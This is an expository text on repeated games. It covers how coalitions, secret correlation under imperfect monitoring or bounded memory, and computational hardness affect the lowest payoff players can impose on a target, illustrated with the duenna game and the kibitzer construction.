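If the game lasts only one month, no arrangement is stable. For example, if Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by moving in together. But suppose that after such a move, Ann and Carol share from the next month on. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 in every later month, which is no better than her current 2 if δ is at least 1/2, so she refuses Carol's offer. Carol would gain from the move but cannot make it alone. Ann and Carol's arrangement is protected in the same way. If Ann left Carol for Bella, Bella and Carol would share from the next month on and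 leave Ann out.

Players in a repeated game can deter group deviations by naming one member of each possible group as its scapegoat and punishing that member as if they had deviated alone. The group needs every member to take part, so the scapegoat's refusal is enough to stop it. Ali and Liu prove that if no two players have equivalent utilities and everyone observes what happens, patient players can sustain the same payoffs against group deviations as against individual ones. These are all the feasible payoff combinations that give each player more than their individual minmax value.

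Punishments must also withstand group deviations, which rules out some familiar ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, endless mutual defection is credible if players can only deviate alone. But two players would both gain by cooperating for a month, since their future would be the same either way. The punishment must be harsher for one player than the other, so that one of them has something to lose by joining the other in a deviation.

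Players with equivalent utilities cannot be divided like this, since whatever hurts one hurts the others. In the heads-or-tails game, all three players can switch together to the same side and immediately get 1. Replacing 1/4 with 1 in the proof above gives L ≥ 1, so a group-proof plan can give them only 1. Even a tiny difference in interests can change this. Ali and Liu describe a two-player game in which both players get 1 in one cell and 0 in the others, so a group-proof plan can give them only 1. If one of the 0, 0 cells is changed to −ε, ε, patient players can sustain payoffs close to 0, however small ε is.

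The theorem implies that the duenna game has no plan that every group will follow, however patient the players are. Ali and Liu's framework allows the players to choose mixed strategies that everyone observes. Since the lovers have identical payoffs, they can reply together to any probability the duenna uses, so a plan that no group abandons must give them at least 1/2. The duenna can reply to any pair of independent strategies, so the plan must also give her at least 3/4. No plan can do both, because the duenna's payoff and the probability of a meeting always add up to 1. If the lovers had a secret coin, her minimum would fall to 1/2 and the two requirements would be compatible.

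Ali and Liu find that payments between members of a group make the group easier to break up if everyone can see the payments, even though a member who gains could use them to compensate one who loses. Consider a firm that can buy up to 10 units in each period, each worth $1 to it, from either of two suppliers who have no costs. In a single period, the firm keeps the whole $10 because it can threaten to buy from the other supplier. With δ = 2/3, the three can sustain a split of $4 for the firm and $3 for each supplier. If the firm and one supplier make a separate deal that gives the firm at least $4, the firm keeps the whole $10 in every later period. The supplier would get at most $6 once and nothing afterwards, an average of $2 instead of $3, so it refuses. If the deal gives the firm less than $4, the others ignore it and the firm has no reason to make it.

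Under this plan, who received the money determines which player is punished. If the payment is secret, the punishment can depend only on whether a deal took place. Suppose that the firm keeps everything after any separate deal. The firm can then give the supplier the whole $10 in the first period. This raises the supplier's average from $3 to $3.33 and the firm's from $4 to $6.67, so both accept.

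A coalition that can make secret payments therefore has a floor of its own. It is the lowest total to which the other players can hold the coalition when its members respond together to maximise their total payoff:

min over a of max over a′ of the sum of uᵢ(a′) over the coalition's members,

where a′ is any outcome the coalition can bring about when the plan is a. No plan in which play depends only on public information can give the coalition a smaller total. Patient players can still sustain every reachable combination of payoffs that exceeds all the individual and coalition floors. In the example, the firm and either supplier can produce the full $10 between them, so each of these two pairs must get at least $10. The total is only $10, which leaves nothing for the other supplier, and the firm keeps everything in every period.

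Ali and Liu apply the result to wages. If everyone can see past wages, patient firms can collude to hold pay down, or workers can refuse low offers together to keep pay up. If only the employer and the worker know what was paid, neither scheme works, and pay settles at what competition in a single period would produce. Workers gain from open wages when many of them compete for a few valuable jobs, and firms gain when workers are scarce.

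## Coordinating through the history of play

When everyone sees every past action, lovers without an outside coin can hold the duenna to 3/4 and no lower, however long they play. Under imperfect monitoring, where players see less of the past actions or see different things, both lovers may know something about the past that the duenna does not, and they can use it as their coin.

The duenna's individually rational payoff is the lowest long-run average to which the lovers can hold her. It is at most the threat value, because the lovers can always toss separate coins every day. *General properties of long-run supergames* (Renault and Tomala, 2011) shows that it is at least the correlated threat value under any kind of monitoring. It is therefore between 1/2 and 3/4, and its exact value depends on the monitoring.

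### Three sources of a secret

Gossner and Hörner use three repeated duenna games to show how little the lovers need in order to coordinate. In one of them, every player receives a nearly perfect report of what the others did. We can picture the lovers' reports as written in blue or black ink, each equally often, and the duenna's as having no colour. With probability at least 1 − ε, all the reports are correct and the lovers' inks match. The lovers go to the bridge after blue and to the cottage after black, so wherever she goes, they meet without her with probability at least (1 − ε)/2. With ε = 0.01, she gets at most 0.505. As ε shrinks, the game approaches one in which everyone observes all past actions and the lovers share a secret coin.

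In another game, the duenna sees everything the lovers do, and the lovers see each other. The lovers hear about her only through a shared rumour, which places her at the bridge or the cottage with equal probability, regardless of where she was. They go where the last rumour placed her. She does not hear the rumours, so she wins only half the time.

Gossner and Hörner add that the lovers' news of the duenna can help them coordinate even when it is highly informative. Suppose they hear a rumour each day of where she was, and it is right 90% of the time. She could usually guess a single rumour, so they would gain little by basing their choice on one. But once a week they can both go to the bridge if the rumours placed her there on an odd number of the last seven days, and otherwise to the cottage. Each wrong rumour changes whether the count is odd or even, so she can predict their choice with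 probability only (1 + 0.8⁷)/2, or about 0.6. On that day they meet without her with probability about 0.4 instead of 0.25.

The last of the three games has public monitoring, meaning that all players observe the same thing. Each evening, everyone learns whether the lovers went to the same place, but not which place. As with the go-between's announcement about the two coins, each lover can work out the other's choice from their own, but the duenna cannot. In Gossner and Hörner's strategy, the lovers toss separate coins on odd days. On even days, they both return to the previous day's place if they matched, and toss separate coins again if they did not.

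This gives the lovers an average payoff of 5/16. They match on half of the odd days, so they meet with probability (1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(1/4) = 3/8 on even days and 1/4 on odd days. Gossner and Hörner state that the lovers get 3/8, but that is their payoff on even days only. The average does reach 3/8 if, on even days, both lovers go wherever the first lover went the day before, whether or not they matched. They then meet with probability 1/2 on every even day.

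The lovers can do better still by reusing one secret. On the first day each tosses a coin to choose a place, and every day after that they both go to the place the first lover chose. The evening announcement is then always that they matched. The duenna already expected this, so she never learns the place, and the lovers' average payoff approaches 1/2.

This works only because she does not observe her own payoff. If she learned each evening whether she had won, she could work out where the lovers had been whenever they were together. They would then share a secret only after a day on which they went to different places. They could toss coins until that happened, go the next day to the place the first lover had just visited, and start again. Each secret takes two days of coin tosses on average, so they would meet with probability (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2)/3 = 1/3.

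### When the past contains no secret

Gossner and Hörner also show that the floor equals the threat value if, whatever independent strategies the players use in a period, the opponents' observations are independent given the target's. Here each player's observations include their own action. As with signals in a one-shot game, it is enough that the opponents' observations are independent given a blurred version of the target's. This condition is necessary and sufficient for one-shot games but only sufficient for repeated games, where the players' observations depend on their actions, so one can no longer choose the game freely to fit the signals.

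The condition must hold for mixed strategies as well as pure ones. With the evening announcement, if both lovers choose fixed places, their observations are not random and so are trivially independent. If they instead choose by tossing coins and the duenna learns that their places matched, then given what she knows, each lover's place determines the other's.

Public announcements about each lover separately leave the floor at the threat value. Suppose there are several meeting places in two districts, and everyone learns which district each lover visited. Given the districts, the lovers' exact places are still independent, and neither lover knows more about the other than the duenna does. The floor also stays at the threat value if the lovers condition their play only on public announcements and ignore their own past choices.

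Punishers whose interests differ may need an incentive to use their secrets against the target. Gossner and Hörner leave open how, in general, to construct equilibria in which the punishers push a player below the threat value.

### Small correlations add up

Now suppose that the duenna observes nothing, and the lovers' only secret is the light that appears in the distant window on one night in a hundred. The light hardly helps them in a single play, but in a repeated game they can watch for it over many nights. They can toss separate coins for 69 nights, then go to the bridge forever if the light has appeared and to the cottage forever if it has not. The probability that it never appears in 69 nights is 0.99⁶⁹, almost exactly 1/2. In Gossner and Hörner's version, the lovers count how often the signal appears and compare the count with its expected value.

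The gain from this depends on the discount factor δ. The lovers' average payoff is about 0.375 if δ is 0.99 and 0.48 if δ is 0.999. If the light appears on only one night in 10,000, they must wait about 6,900 nights, and their payoff is 0.25 if δ is 0.999. They need a δ of 0.99999 to get back to 0.48.

Whether a tiny shared secret can be ignored therefore depends on how patient the players are, and the order of limits matters. The lovers' payoff falls to 1/4 as the light becomes rarer with δ fixed, but it rises to 1/2 as δ approaches 1 with the light's frequency fixed, however low.

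The lovers can use their secret forever because the duenna never learns where they go. If she saw them at the bridge on the 70th night, she would know that they had seen the light, and the secret would be worthless from then on. Gossner and Hörner's main theorem covers the case where the target can tell the opponents' actions apart statistically, meaning that whatever the target does, no mixture of the opponents' other action combinations produces the same distribution of the target's observations as a given combination does. The floor is then arbitrarily close to the threat value if the dependence between the opponents' observations is small enough, and a single bound on that dependence works for every δ. The proof shows that opponents take much longer to build up a useful secret than the target takes to detect how they are using it. The journal version, *When is the lowest equilibrium payoff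 in a repeated game* (Gossner and Hörner 2010), keeps this result.

Nearly perfect monitoring is therefore safe for the target if each player's report only names the others' actions. Coloured ink breaks this condition because it adds information unrelated to anyone's actions.

### The trade-off between meeting and making secrets

When a team reveals a secret by using it to coordinate, it has to keep creating new ones. Gossner and Tomala (2007), in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, find the highest payoff a team can guarantee in a class of such games. The team has to balance its payoff today against the secrets it creates for later, which Gossner and Tomala measure by entropy.

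The entropy of a random event is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the outcome that occurs. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and two separate tosses have 2. An event that is certain has 0. If an event has probability x and otherwise does not happen, the entropy is

H(x) = x log₂(1/x) + (1 − x) log₂(1/(1 − x)).

For the light in the window, H(0.01) is about 0.08 bits, so over a long time the lovers can extract about one fair coin toss from every 12 nights. If the duenna saw where they went, they could use each toss only once and would meet with an average probability of about 0.27.

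Renault and Tomala describe a duenna game that Gossner and Tomala solved exactly. The lovers see everything, but of the two lovers, the duenna sees only where the second goes. In one simple plan, the lovers toss separate coins on odd days, and on even days they both go where the first lover went the day before. They get 1/4 on odd days and 1/2 on even days, an average of 3/8.

They can do better by creating and using secrets on the same day. Suppose they share a secret place for the day, which is equally likely to be the bridge or the cottage. Each lover goes there with probability 1 − x and to the other place with probability x, deciding separately. They are together at the secret place with probability (1 − x)² and together at the other with probability x². The duenna cannot tell which place is the secret one, so they meet without her with probability

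(x² + (1 − x)²)/2.

The lovers' separate random choices create 2H(x) bits of new randomness, which both lovers observe. The duenna sees the second lover, who is equally likely to be at either place, so she learns 1 bit. The lovers can continue indefinitely only if they create at least as much as she learns:

| Probability x of leaving the secret place | Bits created | Bits the duenna learns | Change in the lovers' stock of secrets | Probability of meeting |
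|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.402 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.25 |

The stock stays level when H(x) = 1/2, at x ≈ 0.11. The lovers then meet with probability 0.402, and Gossner and Tomala prove that the lovers cannot guarantee more. The duenna's floor is 0.598, compared with 0.625 under the simple plan. In the bargain from the previous section, the lovers could now keep a very patient duenna at home with a daily gift of 0.6, which would not be enough if they could only randomize independently.

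The same accounting explains why one secret is enough when the duenna learns only whether the lovers matched. If they always match, the announcement has zero entropy, so she learns nothing from it and the lovers never have to replace their secret.

In general, the solution is an average of two strategies, one that builds up secrets and another that uses them up. In the example, a single strategy that does both beats alternating between the first and last rows of the table. Goldberg (2007) reports in *The Need for Nonstationary Strategies* that a single strategy was also enough in every game analysed until then, and solves a three-player game in which the opponents need two.

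For example, suppose the lovers can spend a day at home exchanging letters, which gives them nine secret coin tosses but no chance of meeting that day. If one of them goes out while the other is writing, the duenna finds the letters and the lovers suffer a large loss. They can write on every tenth day and use one toss on each of the other nine, which gives them an average of 0.45. The duenna may know this schedule, because she cannot infer the tosses from it. If they instead followed the same rule every day, they would have to decide by a secret toss when to stay at home, which would use up some of their tosses.

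The formula assumes that all the opponents have the same information, that this information includes everything the target observes, and that the target's observations don't depend on the target's own action. Renault and Tomala list computing the floor without these assumptions as an open problem. Even under these assumptions, computing the floor requires finding the best strategies subject to the entropy constraint. *Informationally optimal correlation* (Gossner, Laraki and Tomala, 2009) solves that problem completely for two opponents with two actions each.

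### Opponents and targets who forget

Limited memory can have the same effect as limited observation. Bavly and Peretz study repeated games in which everyone sees every action but remembers only the most recent ones. A player with recall k follows a rule that depends only on the last k periods. Each player draws one such rule at random before the game and does not randomise again.

The lovers draw their rules independently, but each rule responds to the other lover's past actions, so their actions can become dependent as they play. Their next actions would always look independent to a duenna who remembered everything, but may not to one who forgets. Bavly and Peretz report an earlier result by Peretz that two lovers with recall k can play, approximately, a repeating cycle of 2k days that looks like 2k tosses of a shared coin. If the duenna looks only at the lovers' last m actions and m is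 less than 2k, she never sees a full cycle. Each day looks to her like a fresh toss, so she wins only half the time, even if her memory is nearly twice as long as theirs.

She can improve on this because she also remembers her own actions. By choosing where to go according to what the lovers did earlier, she can leave herself a record that lasts longer than her memory of their actions. But each choice also affects her payoff that day, and the lovers see her choices and might use them to coordinate. Bavly and Peretz's main technical step is a strategy that uses the longer memory without giving the lovers useful information.

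Let the target have recall m and the opponents at most k, and let |A| be the number of possible combinations of all the players' actions. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and all the recalls are long enough, then for any ε > 0

floor ≥ F(2 log₂|A| × k/m) − ε.

Here F(h) is the threat value when the opponents may correlate their actions up to a mutual information of h bits. (If F is not convex, the largest convex function below it takes its place.)

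The ratio k/m arises because the opponents' rules are independent, and only the last k periods of play can link what they do next. Each period has |A| possible outcomes, so k periods contain at most k log₂|A| bits. Over the following m periods, this allows an average correlation of about log₂|A| × k/m bits per period, which is half the amount in the bound.

The duenna game has eight combinations of actions, so the lovers can use at most 6k/m bits per day. With mutual information h, they can at best make the probability z of going to different places satisfy H(z) = 1 − h, and the duenna then gets (1 + z)/2:

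| Duenna's recall as a multiple of the lovers' | Bits of correlation per day, at most | Her floor is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.555 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

These are lower bounds, and her true floor may be higher. Bavly and Peretz also give a simpler bound that does not require computing F:

floor ≥ threat value − 2√(ln|A| × k/m) − ε.

It is weaker, and puts the duenna above 1/2 only if her recall is more than 133 times the lovers'.

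No fixed multiple protects the target in every game. Peretz showed that for any three-player game and any multiple, adding enough copies of one opponent's action brings the target's floor close to the maxmin value. The copies do not change the payoffs, but they let the opponents put more information into each day's play. They increase |A| in the bound.

If m grows faster than any fixed multiple of k, the floor is at least the threat value in the limit. It equals the threat value if m also grows more slowly than exponentially in the recall of the opponent with the shortest recall. If m is exponentially larger than k, the floor can rise above the threat value, up to what the opponents could enforce with pure strategies, which is 1 in the duenna game. The lovers draw their rules once and never randomise again, so a duenna with a long enough memory can work out the rules and then catch them every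 day.

A forgetful target who cannot randomise again during play can also fall below the maxmin value, which is otherwise the lowest possible floor. If the duenna has no memory and cannot randomise again, she goes to the same place every day. The lovers learn the place on the first day and meet at the other one from then on, so her floor is 0. She can guarantee herself the maxmin value of 1/2 only if she can toss a new coin each morning or remember enough to imitate random tosses.

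## How hard the values are to compute

Opponents who want to hold a target to the threat value must first find the strategies that do so. In the duenna game, this takes a few lines of algebra. In larger three-player games, no known algorithm always finds them in a reasonable time, although the maxmin value remains easy to compute.

### Linear programs and products of unknowns

One can find the maxmin value by treating the opponents as a single player and solving a linear program, as in a two-player game. If three players have 100 actions each, the payoff table has a million entries. The program has 101 variables and 10,000 constraints, one for each combination of the opponents' actions, and standard solvers handle it easily. The dual program gives the opponents' best correlated strategy.

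Independent opponents have to choose separate probabilities y(a₂) and z(a₃). Their problem is to minimise w subject to

Σ u(a₁, a₂, a₃) y(a₂) z(a₃) ≤ w for every action a₁ of the target.

This is not a linear program, because the constraints multiply one unknown by another. That alone does not make the problem hard, but Borgs and colleagues proved that approximating the threat value closely is NP-hard, even with three players and payoffs of 0 or 1. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is fast here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

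### A game about colouring a graph

The proof starts from a problem that is already known to be NP-hard. A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. It is three-colourable if one can give each node one of three colours so that no two linked nodes have the same colour. Borgs and colleagues turn any graph into a game:

- Each of the two opponents names a node and a colour.
- The target picks one of the opponents and guesses which node that opponent named.
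- The target gets 1 if the guess is right. The target also gets 1 if the opponents' answers conflict, meaning that they gave the same node different colours or two linked nodes the same colour. Otherwise the target gets 0.

With four nodes, each opponent has 12 actions and the target has 8. The target can always get at least 1/4 by guessing a node at random.

Suppose every pair of nodes is linked except C and D. The graph is three-colourable, with A red, B green, and C and D both blue. The opponents agree on this colouring, and each separately names a random node with its agreed colour. Their answers never conflict, so the target wins only by guessing the node. This happens with probability 1/4, which is therefore the threat value.

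Once the missing link is added, all four nodes are linked to each other and need four colours, so every set of answers the opponents could prepare contains a conflict. Borgs and colleagues show that the threat value is then at least 13/48, or about 0.271. If either opponent names some node with probability 13/48 or more, the target guesses that node. Otherwise, each opponent names every node with probability at least 1 − 3 × 13/48 = 3/16, and the target guesses a random node for one of the opponents. This guess is right with probability 1/4, and when it is wrong the target can still win through a conflict.

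Each opponent can be treated as drawing a colour for every node in advance. The two lists must conflict for at least one of the 16 pairs of nodes that the opponents might name, because two lists without conflict would be the same valid three-colouring. Each pair comes up with probability at least (3/16)², or about 0.035. The target therefore gets at least 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.035, or about 0.276, which is more than 13/48.

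Opponents who share a secret have no such difficulty. They can pick a random node together and both name it with the same colour. Their answers never conflict, whatever the graph, and the target wins with probability 1/4:

| Graph with four nodes | Threat value | Correlated threat value |
|---|---|---|
| One link missing (three-colourable) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All links present (not three-colourable) | between 13/48 and 1/3 | 1/4 |

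The opponents can hold the target to 1/3 on the complete graph by never naming one particular node. The problem is hard only because the opponents act independently. Independent opponents need a colouring that is consistent across the whole graph because neither knows which node the other will name, whereas correlated opponents always name the same node and so don't need one.

It is easy to check whether a graph with four nodes is three-colourable, but the construction works for any number of nodes n. The threat value is 1/n if the graph is three-colourable and at least 1/n + 1/(3n²) if it is not, so a fast algorithm that computed threat values accurately enough to tell these numbers apart would also solve the colouring problem. The opponents' strategies are just as hard to find, because the threat value can be computed from them by working out the payoff of the target's best reply.

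Borgs and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard in two kinds of games with more structure. These are symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and role, and games in which many players choose routes through a road network. In the network game, each opponent represents a variable in a logical formula. The opponent's route sets the variable to true or false and occupies road segments that represent the clauses this choice satisfies. The target suffers a delay of 1 on any segment that someone else uses, so the opponents can be sure of delaying the target only if they can satisfy every clause at once.

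In the network game, the maxmin value is as hard to compute as the threat value, so the difficulty does not come from the opponents randomising independently. If the formula can be satisfied, the opponents can block every route without randomising. If it cannot, every combination of their routes leaves some route open, and a target who chooses a route at random gets more than −1 on average, even against correlated opponents. A linear program still gives the maxmin value, but it has a constraint for every combination of the opponents' routes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of opponents.

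### Irrational threat values

If all the payoffs in a game are fractions or whole numbers, the maxmin value is too, because it is the solution of a linear program with such numbers in it. The threat value can be irrational even in very small games. Hansen and colleagues give an example with two actions per player, which works if the numbers in their table are the target's losses. (If they are payoffs, the threat value is simply 0, because one combination of the opponents' actions pays the target 0 whatever the target does.)

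The example is a duenna game in which a meeting at the cottage is worse for her than a meeting on the bridge. She loses 2 if the lovers meet at the cottage without her and 1 if they meet on the bridge without her. If each lover goes to the bridge with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.586, she loses the same amount at either place:

(2 − √2)² = 2(√2 − 1)² = 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343.

Her threat value is therefore about −0.343. Her maxmin value is −2/3, which she secures by going to the cottage two-thirds of the time.

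In their other example, the payoffs are only 0 and 1 but the target has three actions. Each opponent chooses A or B. The target can bet that both chose A, that opponent 2 chose B, or that opponent 3 chose B, and gets 1 if the bet is right. If each opponent chooses A with probability p, the three bets win with probabilities p², 1 − p and 1 − p. These are equal at p = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which gives a threat value of (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382. Correlated opponents can avoid both choosing B by playing (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A) with probability 1/3 each, which holds the target to the maxmin value of 1/3.

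When a threat value is irrational, an algorithm cannot write it out in full as a fraction or a decimal, but it can still determine whether the value is above or below a given number. This question can be harder than the NP-hard approximation problem. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Hansen later proved that deciding whether a three-player game has a threat value of at most 0 is as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) places this problem between NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

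### Rough approximations

In the colouring proof, the two threat values may differ by only 1/30,000 for a graph with 100 nodes, so the proof leaves open whether a rough estimate is easy to find. Hansen and colleagues first strengthen the proof by copying every action many times. This increases n, the number of actions per player, without changing the values, so the same difference becomes larger compared with 1/n. They show that it is NP-hard to approximate the threat value to within 1/n^c for any positive c, however small.

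They also give an algorithm that works for any fixed error. It relies on a result by Richard Lipton and Neal Young for two-player zero-sum games with payoffs between 0 and 1. In these games, each player can get within ε of the value of the game by picking at random from a list of (ln n)/(2ε²) actions, rounded up, possibly with repeats.

The result can be applied to two opponents by replacing their best independent strategies one at a time. If opponent 3's strategy is held fixed, the target and opponent 2 are left with a two-player game, so a short list can replace opponent 2's strategy. With that list fixed, a short list can replace opponent 3's strategy in the same way. The two replacements raise the target's payoff by at most 2ε in total, so some pair of short lists is nearly as good as the best strategies, and the algorithm finds one by trying every pair.

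The algorithm's running time is n raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. The problem is therefore very unlikely to be NP-hard for a fixed error, but the algorithm is not practical. With 100 actions per player and a total error of 0.1, each list has 922 entries, and each opponent has more than 10^130 possible lists.

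*Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant* (Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin, 2012) gives evidence that no fast algorithm can approximate this value to within a fixed error below about 0.19. (An error of 1/2 is trivial, because one can always answer 1/2.) Such an algorithm could detect planted cliques. That means telling an ordinary random graph from one with an added clique (a set of nodes all linked to each other) much larger than any likely to arise by chance. The known fast methods work only for cliques of at least about √n of the graph's n nodes, and in large graphs the cliques in this proof are far smaller.

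In this three-player game, two opponents each name a node in a graph. The target can bet that the two nodes have no link, or bet on one of many sets of nodes designed to catch an opponent who names the same few nodes too often. If the graph contains a planted clique, both opponents can pick nodes from it at random. The nodes almost always have a link, no single node comes up often, and the threat value is close to 0. Without the planted clique, no two sufficiently large groups of nodes have links between nearly all their members, so the opponents can either spread out, in which case their nodes usually have no link, or concentrate on a few nodes and risk being caught.

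This is the same dilemma as in the game with A and B. Spreading out corresponds to A, which loses if both opponents do it, and concentrating corresponds to B, which the target can catch separately. The threat value is therefore close to 0.382 again, and an algorithm with an error below half of this, about 0.19, could tell the two kinds of graph apart. This evidence is weaker than a proof of NP-hardness because it assumes that planted cliques are hard to detect in typical random graphs.

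The problem is easier if the target has few actions. If the target has k actions, neither opponent needs to mix more than k of theirs. This follows from a result by Lloyd Shapley and Roxy Snow about two-player games, applied to one opponent at a time. Hansen and colleagues' algorithm tries every combination of k actions for each opponent and solves the small game that remains. If each opponent has 100 actions, there are about 24.5 million small games when k is 2, but about 3 × 10^26 when k is 10. Hansen and colleagues also give evidence that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in k.

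### The kibitzer

By the folk theorem, patient players can enforce almost any agreement with threats of punishment. With two players, a linear program finds the punishments, so the theorem gives a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium of the repeated game. With three, finding the punishments can be NP-hard. Borgs and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can always find an equilibrium of the three-player repeated game, even one that doesn't rely on these punishments, unless there is also a fast way to find equilibria in one-shot games with two players.

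The relevant complexity class for finding an equilibrium is PPAD, which contains the search problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a continuous function, meaning a point that the function maps to itself. NP-hardness is not the right standard because every finite game has an equilibrium, so the only question is how to find it. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in PPAD and is as hard as any problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

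The proof adds a player, the kibitzer, to any one-shot game. In each period, while the original players choose their actions, the kibitzer picks one of them and suggests a different action. That player then pays the kibitzer whatever they would have gained in the original game by following the suggestion, or receives the difference if they would have lost. The other players get 0.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier sections, if both players cooperate, the kibitzer can pick player 1, suggest defecting, and earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If both defect, the kibitzer can earn at most 0. In general, the kibitzer's best reply earns 0 if the players are in equilibrium in the original game and more than 0 if they are not.

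In the repeated game with a kibitzer, every player can get at least 0 in each period. An original player does so by choosing a best reply in the original game, and the kibitzer by picking player 1 and drawing a suggestion from player 1's own mixed strategy. Since the payoffs add up to 0, everyone must get exactly 0 in any equilibrium. If in some period the original players were not in equilibrium in the original game, the kibitzer could get more than 0 in that period and at least 0 in every later one, so the repeated game would not be in equilibrium. The original players must therefore play a one-shot equilibrium in every period. If the original game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, they always defect. Patience does not help them, because players who get 0 and can always secure 0 cannot be punished with a lower payoff later.

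An algorithm that finds equilibria of repeated games with three players would therefore also find equilibria of one-shot games with two. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. To find the one-shot equilibrium, the reduction simulates the repeated game with the kibitzer replying optimally, for about 100 periods if the discount factor is 0.99. The kibitzer cannot gain much overall, so in at least half of such simulations the original players are close to a one-shot equilibrium in some period.

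Borgs and colleagues conclude that no fast learning program can be its own best reply in all repeated games with three or more players. If one were, running it would quickly find an equilibrium.

### Punishment by encrypted message

In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) accept the proof but dispute what it implies about real players. Borgs and colleagues assume that each player uses a fast program that chooses probabilities from the public history alone, while a deviator may use any strategy, however hard to compute. Halpern and colleagues assume that deviators also have limited computing power and that players can keep private notes. Players can then coordinate a punishment by sending each other encrypted messages through their moves.

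Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner of the matching secret key can open it. The equilibrium has three phases:

1. **Agreement.** The players repeat a fixed sequence of actions. Its average payoffs are close to those of a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, which a linear program finds. In such an equilibrium, a mediator privately tells each player what to do, and nobody gains by disobeying.
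2. **Exchange of keys.** If someone deviates, each of the others creates a pair of keys and spells out the public one in moves, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One of the punishers then picks a random number, the seed, locks it with each of the other punishers' public keys, and spells out the results in the same way.
3. **Punishment.** The punishers feed the seed and the number of the period into a function whose output looks random to anyone who does not know the seed. They use the output as a shared coin and play their best correlated punishment forever.

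The deviator sees every move but cannot work out the seed, so the lovers could use this method to push the duenna's payoff from 3/4 down to almost 1/2. This does not contradict the result that her floor is 3/4 when everyone sees all past actions, because that result allows her unlimited computing power. The public key and the locked message together determine the seed, so with that power she could find it and go wherever the lovers went. She would then win every day, and the lovers would do worse than if they had tossed separate coins.

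The exchange of keys also takes time. Suppose it lasts 1,000 days, and the duenna wins every day during the exchange and half the time afterwards. Her average payoff is about 0.55 if her discount factor is 0.9999, but about 0.82 if it is 0.999. In the second case, the lovers would do better to toss separate coins from the start.

Because a linear program finds both the agreement and the punishments, Halpern and colleagues can compute an approximate equilibrium quickly for any fixed number of players who are patient enough. Adding a kibitzer to the film game, in which meeting at either film gives one spouse 2 and the other 1, shows why correlation matters so much. Without a shared coin, the couple cannot hold the kibitzer below 0. With one, they go together to her favourite half the time and to his the other half, and each averages 1.5. If the kibitzer suggests that the wife always go to her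 favourite, she would average only 1, so the kibitzer loses 0.5 to her. The kibitzer loses at least as much with every other suggestion. The couple can therefore hold the kibitzer to −0.5, and the players no longer have to keep to one-shot equilibria.

The two results depend on different assumptions:

| | Borgs and colleagues | Halpern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a player's program can use | Public history | Public history and private notes |
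| Deviations the equilibrium must withstand | All | Those that a fast program can compute |
| Lowest punishment | Threat value | Close to the correlated threat value |
| Unproved assumption | PPAD has no fast randomised algorithms | Secure public-key encryption exists |
| Finding an approximate equilibrium with three players | As hard as for a one-shot game with two | Fast, if players are patient enough |

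Halpern and colleagues point out that private notes make no difference if deviators can compute anything, so the crucial assumption is that deviators' computing power is limited. This seems reasonable, since the difficulty of computing equilibria matters only because real players have limited computing power. However, "fast" describes how running time grows as games get larger, so their definition of equilibrium applies to infinite sequences of ever larger games and guarantees nothing about any particular game with keys of a particular length.

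Halpern and colleagues' basic equilibrium relies on an endless punishment that may hurt the punishers, so they construct a second one in which the punishment lasts for a limited time and play then returns to the agreement. This second equilibrium also has to hold up against a player whose program happens to contain the right secret key. Such a program exists for every public key, even if nobody could find it quickly. Halpern and colleagues limit the damage by never using the same key for long.

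By their account, Olivier Gossner had already used encrypted coordination to reach payoffs between the correlated threat value and the threat value, in 1998 with public communication and in 2000 without it. His results were for three players who do not discount the future, and he did not study how hard the strategies are to find.

### Finding any equilibrium of a team game

In a game between a team and a single adversary, a team-maxmin equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium for the team. It holds the adversary to the threat value, so finding one is NP-hard in general. Finding just any Nash equilibrium is easier, because it may be a bad one for the team.

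Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding an approximate equilibrium of a team game against one adversary is in the class CLS (continuous local search). Every problem in CLS reduces to moving downhill on a smooth function until no small step leads noticeably lower. These problems are all in PPAD, and researchers believe they are easier than the hardest problems in PPAD. For a team game, the function is a smoothed version of the adversary's best-reply payoff, which the team tries to lower. When small steps no longer lower it noticeably, a linear program finds a strategy for the adversary that completes an approximate equilibrium.

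In the duenna game, this search can stop at an approximate equilibrium in which the lovers almost never meet. If the lovers go to the bridge with probabilities p and q, both close to 1, the duenna's best-reply payoff is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). At p = q = 0.99, this payoff changes at a rate of only 0.01 in either probability, so a search that ignores rates this small stops there.

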